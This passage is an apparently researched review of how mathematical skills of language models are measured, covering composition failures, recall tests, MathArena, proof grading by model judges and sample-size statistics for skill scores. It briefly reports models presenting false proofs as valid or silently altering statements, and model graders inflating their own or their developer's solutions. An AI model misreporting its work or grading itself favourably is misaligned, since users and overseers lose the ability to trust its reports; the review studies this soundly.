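*Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) gives a simpler example of failing to recognize that a skill applies. It asks models for the integer solution of *x*² + *x* = 3. The models could solve quadratics and identify integers, but on problems like this they tended to miss that no integer solution exists. The paper calls this a failure to combine knowledge, though it is closer to a failure to check a condition, which the model could easily have done.

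In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested six models on 354 competition problems. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the problems fell into what they call the *composition gap*, where the model solved every goal alone at least once but never solved the whole problem, even when it had the answers to all the goals. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

These percentages don't show how common the failure is in ordinary use, because the researchers selected problems that one 8-billion-parameter model had failed as a whole despite solving every part. They also didn't test the final step, which turns the intermediate results into the answer, because that would have given the answer away. A model in the composition gap may therefore lack the skill for that step.

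A closer look weakens the result further. The researchers had judged 18 cases to be genuine failures by one model to combine skills, but a different model of the same size, given the same help, solved 16 of them at least once, and five had faulty reference answers. One case held up well. Qwen3-8B solved both goals in all eight attempts and received both answers, but still failed the problem all eight times, while gpt-oss-20b solved it six times out of eight with the same help. Qwen3-8B clearly had the two tested skills, and eight failures in a row are very unlikely to be slips.

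Counting a goal as solved after one success in eight attempts is also lenient. *Composition Collapse* (2026), which uses factual questions instead of mathematics, applies a stricter test of whether a model reliably knows each part. That test removed 15% to 44% of the cases that would otherwise have counted as tests of combining knowledge.

### Planning and calculating as separate tests

*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests abilities a model would need as an agent, a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps. It defines ten basic mathematical capabilities, including calculation, modelling and applying theorems. Separate tasks measure whether a model can plan a solution, use a single capability, and find and repair mistakes in a partial solution.

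GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 100% on MATH, but they differed on these tasks. GPT-5.2 was better at writing complete plans (85.1% to 66.2%), while Gemini was better at calculation (88.7% to 77.4%). Both did much worse at choosing the next step of a partly finished solution, where GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% and Gemini 34.2%.

The low scores for the next step may be partly due to the marking, which compares the model's choice with a single reference solution and so can penalize a different but valid step. Some other scores are hard to believe as measures of skill. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-72B got only 6.0% on calculation but 85.9% on MATH, where most problems require calculation. It probably failed to follow the task's instructions or answer format. The study doesn't test models on both a whole problem and its parts, so it can't explain why a model failed a particular problem.

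### Do current models still show the gap?

The strongest models in these experiments on combining skills are at least a year old. The best evidence about a more recent model comes from an October 2026 experiment that did not test combining skills. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had solved in all three attempts, then put several unrelated ones in the same prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell by about 7 points when it had to answer ten questions at once.

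The researchers traced such losses to shorter reasoning. In a typical case, the length of reasoning per question was proportional to $k^{-0.54}$, where $k$ is the number of questions in the prompt. With ten questions, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Accuracy fell most on the questions that needed the most reasoning, while the model usually still solved the easy ones.

In any test that compares short parts with a long whole, a model may do worse on the whole because it spends less effort on each part. Under the product rule, that would count as a failure to combine skills. Comparing chained problems with unrelated problems in the same prompt, as Hosseini and colleagues did, helps rule out this explanation.

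Newer models also seem less affected by it in mathematics. With six MATH problems in each prompt, the accuracy of an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 93.0% to 69.8%. The accuracy of Qwen3.8 27B, released in 2026, fell only from 98.1% to 96.7%.

Results on hard benchmarks suggest that the best models now combine skills very reliably. If one of the hardest FrontierMath problems takes 20 steps, then by the product rule GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% implies that each step succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The true rate per step could be lower, because a model that checks its work can correct some mistakes before it answers.

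## Does a correct answer show that the model has the skill?

Item B in the first section is to find the sum of the roots of *x*² − 6*x* + 4 = 0. Its only label is Vieta's formulas, and the answer is 6. A model can produce 6 without having that skill. It might guess a small whole number or reproduce the answer from its training data. It might use the quadratic formula to find the roots, 3 + √5 and 3 − √5, and add them. Or it might apply the false rule that the sum is the number in front of *x* without its sign. That rule gives 20 instead of 4 for the equation in the stone problem.

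The quadratic formula is a valid method, so in that case the fault is in the label rather than the model. Guesses, remembered answers and false rules are a bigger concern, because a model that relies on them will fail on other problems.

DINA covers all these cases with *g*, the chance that a model without the necessary skills answers correctly anyway. Suppose *c* is 0.9 and a model starts with a 50% chance of having the skill. A correct answer raises that chance to 82% if *g* is 0.2, but only to 64% if *g* is 0.5. DINA uses the same *g* for every model that lacks a skill. If one model saw the item in training and the others didn't, its true chance of success is higher than *g*, and DINA will overestimate its skill.

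### Pupils and prerequisites

A solver who understands a problem should also be able to solve simpler problems that use the same underlying ideas. This is the central assumption of *knowledge space theory*, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985 to describe how people's knowledge is organised. In September 2026, Cui and colleagues used the theory to test language models. They argue that a model that answers 3 × 3 correctly but not 3 + 3 is probably relying on memory or surface patterns.

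The researchers used their 4,118 school problems, which are labelled with concepts from New York's mathematics standards. Experts have recorded which concepts depend on which others. One problem counts as a prerequisite of another if every concept in the first is a prerequisite of some concept in the second. Each problem has 16.4 prerequisite problems on average.

For each problem that a solver got right, the researchers calculated the share of its prerequisites that the solver also got right. The solvers were eight language models and 18,066 pupils who had used an online learning platform. The last three columns below cover only problems that the solver answered correctly.

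| Solver | Accuracy | Share of prerequisites right | All prerequisites right | All prerequisites right (problems with checked labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9% | 86.2% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% | 28.1% |
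| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 82.8% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6% | 79.0% | 20.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate than the pupils, but it got every prerequisite right for only a quarter of its correct answers, compared with almost three-quarters for the pupils. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is less coherent than people's, and that their correct answers may often come from pattern matching.

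The size of this gap depends heavily on how many prerequisites are counted for each problem. The pupils and Qwen3-Next 80B got almost the same share of prerequisites right, about 94%. A solver who gets each one right 94% of the time, independently, will have a perfect record 73% of the time with five prerequisites but only 37% of the time with 16. So the pupils could have done better than this model just because they had attempted fewer of each problem's prerequisites.

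The models attempted all of a problem's prerequisites, but pupils may well have attempted only some of them. The average pupil answered 286 of the 7,645 questions in the full dataset, or less than 4%, according to *MBP-KT* (2026), a paper on predicting pupils' answers. If pupils had picked questions at random, they would have attempted, on average, fewer than one of a typical problem's 16 prerequisites. They probably attempted more than that, since lessons group related problems together.

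Cui and colleagues don't explain how they treated problems a pupil never attempted. They can't have counted these problems as wrong, because the pupils' figure would then be far below 72.7%. They may have left them out, or they may have pooled many pupils' answers, as they did elsewhere in the study. Pooling would also favour the pupils, because individual slips would average out.

The share of perfect records fell for six of the eight models in the analysis of problems with checked labels, which had only 7.7 prerequisites per problem. Having fewer prerequisites should have made a perfect record easier, and Cui and colleagues write that it did. The choice of problems and labels evidently matters too, since different labels would produce different prerequisites. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025) identifies three concepts for most questions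 in the same dataset, while Cui and colleagues nearly always have one.

The models also answered an English translation of the Chinese problems. If 2% of the translations were faulty, about 28% of the problems with 16 prerequisites would have at least one faulty prerequisite. An accuracy of 84% on school problems is surprisingly low for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out in 2026, so some of its errors may come from the problems or the answer format.

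Accuracy on prerequisites is a fairer basis for comparison. Pupils' accuracy on prerequisites was 14 points higher than their overall accuracy, but for the four most accurate models the difference was only about one point. Material from earlier in the curriculum seems to be much easier for children but hardly any easier for these models. This is reasonable evidence that the models' errors don't follow the order in which schools teach, but much weaker evidence that the models answer correctly without having the skill. As Cui and colleagues acknowledge, a prerequisite can be harder than the problem that builds on it. A model may also get a prerequisite wrong through a slip.

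The researchers also gave models three worked examples before each of 1,417 problems. Examples taken from a problem's prerequisites lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and raised it by 0.7 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.5 for Qwen3-Next 80B. Examples that used the same skill or had similar wording helped more, and for Qwen2.5-32B, random examples helped just as much. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that models match patterns instead of building on prior knowledge. But a model that already knows the prerequisites has little to gain from seeing them again. The researchers didn't run the experiment with pupils, so we don't know whether such examples would have helped them more.

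Finally, they tested whether stronger solvers can do everything that weaker ones can. They measured what share of the weaker solver's correct answers the stronger one also got right, then rescaled the result so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. The result for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.38, because GPT-4.1 mini solved about 91% of the problems Claude solved, compared with the 85% expected by chance.

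The problems known by groups of weak, average and strong pupils overlapped almost completely. However, each group had about 5,400 members, and the researchers counted a problem as known if the group's average accuracy on it was above 50%. They were therefore comparing single models with large groups, and two individual pupils would probably overlap much less. The result for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude is more useful as evidence that models with nearly equal scores can fail on different problems, though some of the differences will be random slips.

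### Altered problems and new ones

We can detect recall by changing a problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. If item B becomes *x*² + 6*x* + 4 = 0, the roots add up to −6. A model that remembers the answer 6 or uses the false rule will now fail, but the quadratic formula still works.

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctoral students write two altered versions of 279 level-5 problems from MATH, both with new answers. In one version, only inessential details change, usually the numbers, and the original method still works. The other version looks just as similar to the original but needs a different, harder method.

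| Model | Original problems | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B's results are the clearest sign of recall. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath solved 32% of the training problems in their original form but only 7% after the inessential changes. On the test problems, it scored 5% before the changes and 8% after. It had apparently memorised solutions without learning to carry out the methods.

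Training on those 164 problems is legitimate. But if test problems get into a model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*, its benchmark score can rise in the same way without any gain in skill.

Inessential changes made little difference to most of the other models. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues varied the numbers in MATH problems and found relative drops of 58% to 80%. In the newer study, only MetaMath's score fell that much.

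The lower scores on problems that need a new method are harder to interpret, because these problems are harder for any solver. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random to present, and the solver must find the probability that they are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36.

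Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the other ten, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. So it had the skills for the problem but sometimes missed the change. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorization of this kind.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. For current models, the best evidence about recall comes from new problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a testing platform that each month takes questions from recent research papers and retires them after three months. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had just settled an open problem. Models can run calculations but can't search the internet.

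GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% on the August edition and 90.4% on the October edition. Models almost always do about equally well on editions published before and after their release, which suggests that answers remembered from training add little to their scores and can't explain why the best models now score so highly.

MathArena also gives models false statements to prove. At first, its team made these by altering true results from recent papers, and models regularly claimed to have proved them. The August edition instead used claims that new papers had refuted. GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it.

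Some other leading models are less careful. A model would score 66.7% if every answer stated that it had no proof, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% in October, so some of its answers must have presented a false proof as valid or changed the statement without disclosing the change.

### From answers to proofs

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is about the expression

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k+\binom{n}{1}^k+\cdots+\binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1} .$$

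Solvers have to find every positive integer *k* that makes the expression an integer for every positive integer *n*. When *n* is 2, the expression equals (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is an integer only if *k* is even. A solver can therefore rule out odd values in one line, test a few even ones and guess correctly that every even *k* works. Proving it is the hard part, but the guess would get full marks on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

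In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Eleven models tried each problem four times. The leading models of the time matched top human competitors in contests with numerical answers, such as the AIME, but the highest average mark here was 12.6 out of 42, for an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. Seven models scored less than 5%.

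The first error in a solution was most often faulty logic, such as an unjustified step or a crucial claim that the model called trivial. Models also tended to check small cases and then assert that the pattern always holds. Most models were good at algebra and arithmetic. The experts' notes therefore give a rough skill profile of strong calculation and weak justification, which nobody could have worked out from the final answers.

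However, USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, which could explain much of the gap. We can't tell from the low USAMO marks how many of the models' correct AIME answers rested on bad arguments. Someone would have to mark the working behind those answers.

Models improved quickly at olympiad proofs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. On the March 2026 USAMO, Enterprise DNA reports scores of 95% for GPT-5.4, 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks at the IMO.

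Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Even a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed the gold-medal standard of 29 points, scoring 30 on the same problems in Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*.

Models took a little longer to solve research problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that in June, the best model in First Proof's second round got six or seven of the ten problems right. A single system could therefore have earned most or all of the seven passes described earlier. That result and the open problems AI has solved since then show that the strongest models can both find answers and write proofs. For weaker models, a high answer score is still poor evidence that they can write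 proofs.

### Marking each step

If a marker judges each step of the stone problem separately, one solution provides evidence of the model's skill with the equation, Vieta's formulas and the fractions. The marker can also see whether the model used the quadratic formula instead of Vieta's formulas, and withhold credit for the latter if it did.

Marking steps also corrects the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a model lacks a skill because its answer is wrong. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, a model correctly works out that two daughters planted five flowers each, then gives 6 as its final answer. Checking only the answer would count the error against skills the model had just used correctly.

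This approach relies on the written steps, but Amjad and colleagues note that it's uncertain how faithfully such steps reflect the way a model reached its answer. The problem is less serious for proofs, because writing a valid argument is the skill being tested.

Marking proofs by hand is slow, so researchers often use language models as markers. These models are very reliable at simple checks. MathArena's marker, which checks whether a final answer matches the reference, agreed with the correct label for 99.65% of responses. Its marker for the false statements agreed with a person on 95 out of 100 responses, and the person was wrong on three of the other five. That marker only has to recognise whether the model claimed to prove the statement, since any proof of a false statement must be wrong.

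Judging whether an argument is valid is harder. When Petrov and colleagues tried automatic marking in 2025, o3-mini gave its own USAMO solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts had given them 0.9. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but they favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, including its own.

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the faulty steps in a solution. The faulty solutions are correct ones to which GPT-4o added errors such as circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, the best of 25 models scored 68.8 and people scored 83.8. Some models mostly seemed to approve whatever they read. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, for example, scored 100 on solutions with no errors but 47.4 on those with missing conditions.

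The most recent test, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), also used planted errors. It compared the marks that experts and models gave to 48 faulty solutions, prepared for the test, to the USAMO 2025 problems. It measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Two experts agreed at 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, no model reached 0.70 under the standard methods. Without the solution and scheme, the best score was 0.53.

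The models also differed in how leniently they marked. Even after the researchers took the most common of 16 marks, Kimi K2.5 gave on average about 2.2 points too many out of 7, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 too many, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave about 0.6 too few. A skill-resolved evaluation that used only one of these markers would overstate or understate every skill that depends on proofs.

A better marking procedure can help. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair the arguments were, focusing on the most promising marks. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from about 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did no better than it had with the best ordinary prompt. The study didn't include the strongest current models, which may be better markers. It's also unclear whether planted errors are as easy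 to spot as the ones models make themselves.

These results make the USAMO scores from March 2026 less certain, because a jury of three language models marked the solutions. RedNote's perfect score at the IMO is more reliable, since the company submitted its solutions to the organisers for marking.

A proof in Lean avoids the problem, because a computer checks every step. In September 2026, MathArena tested models on 53 recent research results that its team considered feasible to prove in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 25, Gemini 4 Argon 21 and GPT-6.1 Sol 19, although GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score of the three on that month's final-answer questions. Failures on this test are hard to interpret, because a model may be able to do the mathematics but not express it in Lean. A successful proof is valid, but it may not use the skill that the question is labeled as testing, since Lean accepts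 any correct method.

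## How many problems does a skill score need?

A skill score depends on which problems are in the test, and chance affects the score more when the skill has fewer problems. GAUSS, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues released in September 2025, is an extreme case, with 26 detailed skills and only about 40 problems.

### The design of GAUSS

Zhang and colleagues sort twelve skills into three domains:

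- **Knowledge and understanding:** remembering mathematical knowledge, understanding theories, and computation.
- **Problem solving and communication:** a general framework for attacking problems, logical reasoning, and writing.
- **Learning, meta-skills and creativity:** learning new material, intuition, meta-skills (such as abstract thinking), modelling, generalization, and creativity.

All the skills except modelling have two to four sub-skills. Logical reasoning, for example, consists of constructing proofs and evaluating other people's arguments.

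Many of the problems test things that a benchmark of final answers can't. One contains a flawed proof that all perfect numbers are even. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) GPT-5-thinking, the model tested, correctly identified the false assumption that every divisor of a perfect number is also perfect. In another problem, the solver must choose the more elegant of two proofs. In a third, the solver must move one digit to make 62 − 63 = 1 true. Making the 6 in 62 an exponent gives 2⁶ − 63 = 1, but the model didn't find this solution.

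Each answer gets points under a marking scheme and then counts as a pass or a fail. The score for a sub-skill is the percentage of its problems that the model passed. A skill's *balanced score* is the plain average of its sub-skill scores, and its *weighted score* is the percentage of all its problems that the model passed. Zhang and colleagues prefer the balanced score because it keeps sub-skills with more problems from dominating. But it also lets one problem determine half of a skill's score. In logical reasoning, GPT-5-thinking failed the only problem on constructing proofs and passed both problems on evaluating arguments, so its balanced score is 50% and its weighted score is 67%.

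The model passed 17 of the 40 problems (42.5%):

| Skill | Problems passed | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of knowledge | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Understanding theories | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Computation | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Problem-solving framework | 1 of 6 | 25% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| Writing | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Intuition | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| Meta-skills | 3 of 5 | 67% |
| Learning new material | 2 of 3 | 50% |
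| Modelling | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Generalization | 1 of 4 | 17% |
| Creativity | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is good at organising knowledge, finding logical flaws and posing problems, but has "persistent difficulties" with applying theorems and symbolic computation. They acknowledge that the pool of problems is small and doesn't cover every subject, and that proofs and creative work are hard to grade. They plan to collect more problems from volunteers.

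Hyperbolic Labs, the company where the benchmark was developed, repeats the scores of 0% and 17% in its summary without saying how many problems they came from. It also suggests using the model to check the logic of other answers, although the model had passed only two problems of that kind.

### What one to four problems can show

Sixteen of the 26 sub-skills have one problem, seven have two, two have three, and one has four. (The appendix contains two problems on geometric intuition where the table of results counts one, but the model failed both.)

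With so few problems, the usual margin of error is unreliable. The standard error is zero when a model solves none or all of the items, so failing the only item for a skill would seem to prove that the model can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several alternatives on simulated data. One, the *exact interval*, includes every true success rate at which the observed result would not be too unlikely. If a model fails all four of its items, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^4 = 0.025$ gives a rate of about 60%.

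The table compares these intervals with what the GAUSS paper says about the sub-skills.

| Sub-skill | Passed | Exact 95% interval | Description in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding theorems | 0 of 1 | 0–97.5% | "Fails to demonstrate conceptual grasp of statements" |
| Constructing proofs | 0 of 1 | 0–97.5% | "Cannot assemble coherent, rigorous argument" |
| Posing new problems | 1 of 1 | 2.5–100% | "Generates meaningful, well-posed questions" |
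| Evaluating arguments | 2 of 2 | 16–100% | "Reliably spots flaws and checks soundness" |
| Developing unifying theories | 1 of 3 | 1–91% | "Occasional synthesis, but lacks consistency" |
| Applying strategies | 0 of 4 | 0–60% | "Strategy selection/translation to steps is missing" |

A model that constructs proofs correctly 90% of the time would still have a 10% chance of failing if it were tested on only one proof problem. An unreliable model that finds only a third of the flaws in arguments would pass two problems out of two about 11% of the time. The result for applying strategies is the strongest evidence of a weakness, but even that is compatible with a success rate of 50%.

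Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide and recommend others, including one that assumes all success rates are equally likely before any results are seen. That interval runs from 1% to 84% for no successes in one attempt and from 1% to 52% for none in four, which is still too wide to support the descriptions.

The scores would look about as uneven if the model had no strengths or weaknesses. Suppose it had a 42.5% chance of passing any problem, whatever the skill. That rate lies inside the interval for all 26 sub-skills. We would expect about 20 of them to score exactly 0% or 100% by chance, mainly because a sub-skill with one problem can't score anything else. The actual number was 23. The model may well have real strengths and weaknesses, but this test is too small to reveal them.

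The comparison with an older model, o4-mini-high, has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report gains in five sub-skills, each with one or two problems, and advise caution because the older model's evaluation was incomplete. Even if one model passed all three problems in a sub-skill and the other failed all three, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Significance would require four problems, and only one of the 26 sub-skills has that many.

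These calculations assume that the problems are a random sample of everything the sub-skill covers, but they aren't. Six of the 40 problems concern Schramm–Loewner evolution, a theory of random curves that one of the benchmark's authors works on. These six include both problems on stating key results and the only one on understanding theorems. GPT-5-thinking failed all three, possibly because it knew little about this theory. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on a reading benchmark up to three times as large.

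A skill score also depends on how the answers are marked. In the four problems on applying strategies, three of the model's final answers matched the reference solutions, and it earned three of the eight available points. But it didn't get full marks on any of the problems, so its score was zero. Its only pass in abstract thinking was for a proof in which it called the remaining details "routine" without working them out. A stricter marker could have reduced that score from 33% to 0%.

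This doesn't weaken the general case for skill scores. GAUSS's design could produce an informative profile if each sub-skill had enough problems, but the published profile of GPT-5-thinking isn't informative.

### How many items are enough?

For larger samples, the standard error from the first section works well, and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. If the true rate is 60%, the margin is 19 percentage points for 25 items, 10 for 100 items and 5 for 400. Halving the margin requires four times as many items. Giving each of the 26 sub-skills in GAUSS 100 items would require 2,600 problems, each with its own solution and marking scheme.

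Telling two models apart takes more items, because both scores are uncertain. In a simplified form of Miller's formula, the number of items for each model is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{V_A+V_B}{\delta^2} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference we want to detect, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the variances of each model's result on a single item, equal to $p(1-p)$ for a model with a success rate of $p$. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% *power*). If both models solve about 60% of the items, each variance is about 0.24. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 375 items per model, and a 20-point difference takes about 94.

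### Shared items and repeated runs

The figure of 375 applies when each model is tested on its own sample of items. If both models answer the same items, fewer are usually enough. An unusually hard set of fraction problems lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears when we subtract one from the other. In the formula, $V_A + V_B$ becomes $V_A + V_B - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, where the covariance measures how strongly the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

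Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is close to $p(1-p)$ on most benchmarks. That is half the value for separate samples, so about 190 shared items would be enough instead of 375 per model. The reduction would be smaller if the two models' failures overlapped less, and if one model tended to fail where the other succeeded, shared items would make the comparison less precise than separate samples.

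By this rule, MathCAMPS has enough problems per standard (about 110) to detect a difference of about 13 points between two models with 80% power, but not enough to detect most smaller differences with the same power.

Language models can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Averaging the results of several runs reduces this source of error, but not the error that comes from the choice of items. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success on an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In that case, 25 items give a margin of about 20 points after one run and 12 points after ten, and more runs could not reduce it below 11 points. Asking 250 different items once each takes the same number of answers as ten runs of 25, but gives a margin of 6 points.

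Repeated runs help more when comparing two models on the same items, because subtracting the scores removes much of the effect of item difficulty. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, Wang found that the standard error due to the choice of items was typically less than half that due to varying answers. If the same were true within one skill, many runs on about 40 shared items could detect the difference that would take 190 items with one run. But the 40 items would still have to represent the skill fairly. Running GAUSS's one difficult integral a thousand times would have measured the model's success on that integral very precisely, but shown almost nothing about other calculations.

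### Looking at a hundred skills at once

Even with enough items for each skill, comparing models on a long list of skills will produce false discoveries. Suppose two models are equally good at all of 100 skills, and we call a difference significant if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. On average, five skills will show a significant difference by chance. If the skills are independent, the probability of finding at least one is over 99%. A report that includes only the largest gaps will therefore contain mostly noise.

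The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of skills, which makes it 0.05% for each. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but raises the number of shared items needed per skill to detect a 10-point difference from about 190 to 450. With less strict corrections, a small proportion of the reported differences will be false. Researchers can also use one set of items to find promising differences and another to check them.

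### Narrow skills or more items?

Dividing a fixed number of items among more skills leaves fewer items for each. The table shows what happens if we spread MATH's 5,000 test items evenly over different sets of categories and a model solves 60% of the items.

| Categories | Items in each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 subjects | 714 | 4 points |
| 35 combinations of subject and difficulty | 143 | 8 points |
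| 117 skills, as in the list by Didolkar and colleagues | 43 | 15 points |
| 793 concepts and exercise types, as in the practice problems for MATH | 6 | 38 points |

The last margin is only a rough guide, because the formula is unreliable for six items. Real skills are also unevenly distributed, so the rarest would have fewer than six items. FrontierMath originally had about 300 problems in 23 categories, and Bowyer and colleagues note that some categories had fewer than three problems.

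Scores for broader skills have smaller margins of error, but they can still be misleading. A single fractions score for phi-2, for example, would hide the fact that it was much better at comparing fractions than at multiplying them. Labelling each problem with several skills gives every skill more problems, but a wrong answer then no longer shows which skill was responsible.

*Adaptive testing* gets more information from each item by choosing the next one according to the answers so far. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program estimates the model's ability, picks the item that would be most informative at that level, updates the estimate, and repeats until the standard error is small enough. If all items have the same discrimination, nine that the model has a 50% chance of solving give as much information about its ability as 25 that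 it has a 90% chance of solving. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a study in which this kind of selection reduced the number of items by up to 90%.

Most of this work estimates a single ability, but *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) also tests a version that estimates several and chooses items to reduce the uncertainty across all of them. The same idea could apply to a skill profile, using few items for skills whose level is already clear and more for those still in doubt.

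However, the program usually needs difficulty estimates based on earlier models' answers, and a new benchmark has no such answers. The chosen items also aren't representative, so the percentage the model gets right can't be used directly as its score, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) stresses the need for a suitable correction. Wang argues that when a model's answers vary a lot between runs, a few questions can't give a reliable result, however carefully they are chosen. Adaptive testing also can't help when a skill has only one or two items.

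Another option is *pooling*, which uses results on related skills to improve the estimate for each one. Bowyer and colleagues use a suitable model for questions that come in groups. Each group has its own success rate, and these rates are scattered around a common rate $\theta$. If the model solves $y$ of the $n$ items in a group, the estimate for that group is

$$\frac{y + d\,\theta}{n + d} ,$$

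where $d$ is larger if the groups tend to have similar rates. With $d = 10$, the common rate counts as much as ten extra items. Applied to GAUSS with a common rate of 42.5%, this would give estimates between 30% and 52% for all 26 sub-skills, instead of scores from 0% to 100%. The value of 10 is only an illustration, and 40 problems are too few to estimate $d$ well.

Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide an unusual weakness. Suppose a model solves about 60% of fraction problems in general but can't compare fractions at all. With $d = 10$, the pooled estimate for comparing fractions is still 43% after four failures in a row, and it only falls to 12% after 40.

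## Does a skill profile say more than the overall or topic score?

Pooling moves every skill score towards the model's average. If that average already predicts how well the model does at each skill, separate scores add little, even with plenty of items per skill. Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which is good evidence for this objection.

### A general factor across benchmarks

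*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results of more than 5,000 language models on six benchmarks. Only GSM8K is devoted to mathematics. The others test science, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each of six benchmarks using item response theory. They then applied *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could produce the correlations between scores. A single quantity, or *general factor*, accounted for 79.3% of the variation in the six abilities. The benchmarks overlap so much that 858 of their 28,632 items are enough to estimate a model's average score with a typical error of about 0.6 points.

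*IQ Test for LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for 60 models and 44 tasks, but finds a small set of underlying skills instead of one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, which would make little sense if the benchmark scores weren't correlated.

Scores for two skills within algebra could vary more independently than benchmark scores for common sense and school mathematics do, even if those benchmark scores are closely related and although the algebra skills are more alike. Each benchmark score is an average over hundreds of items, so a model's strength in one skill can cancel out its weakness in another.

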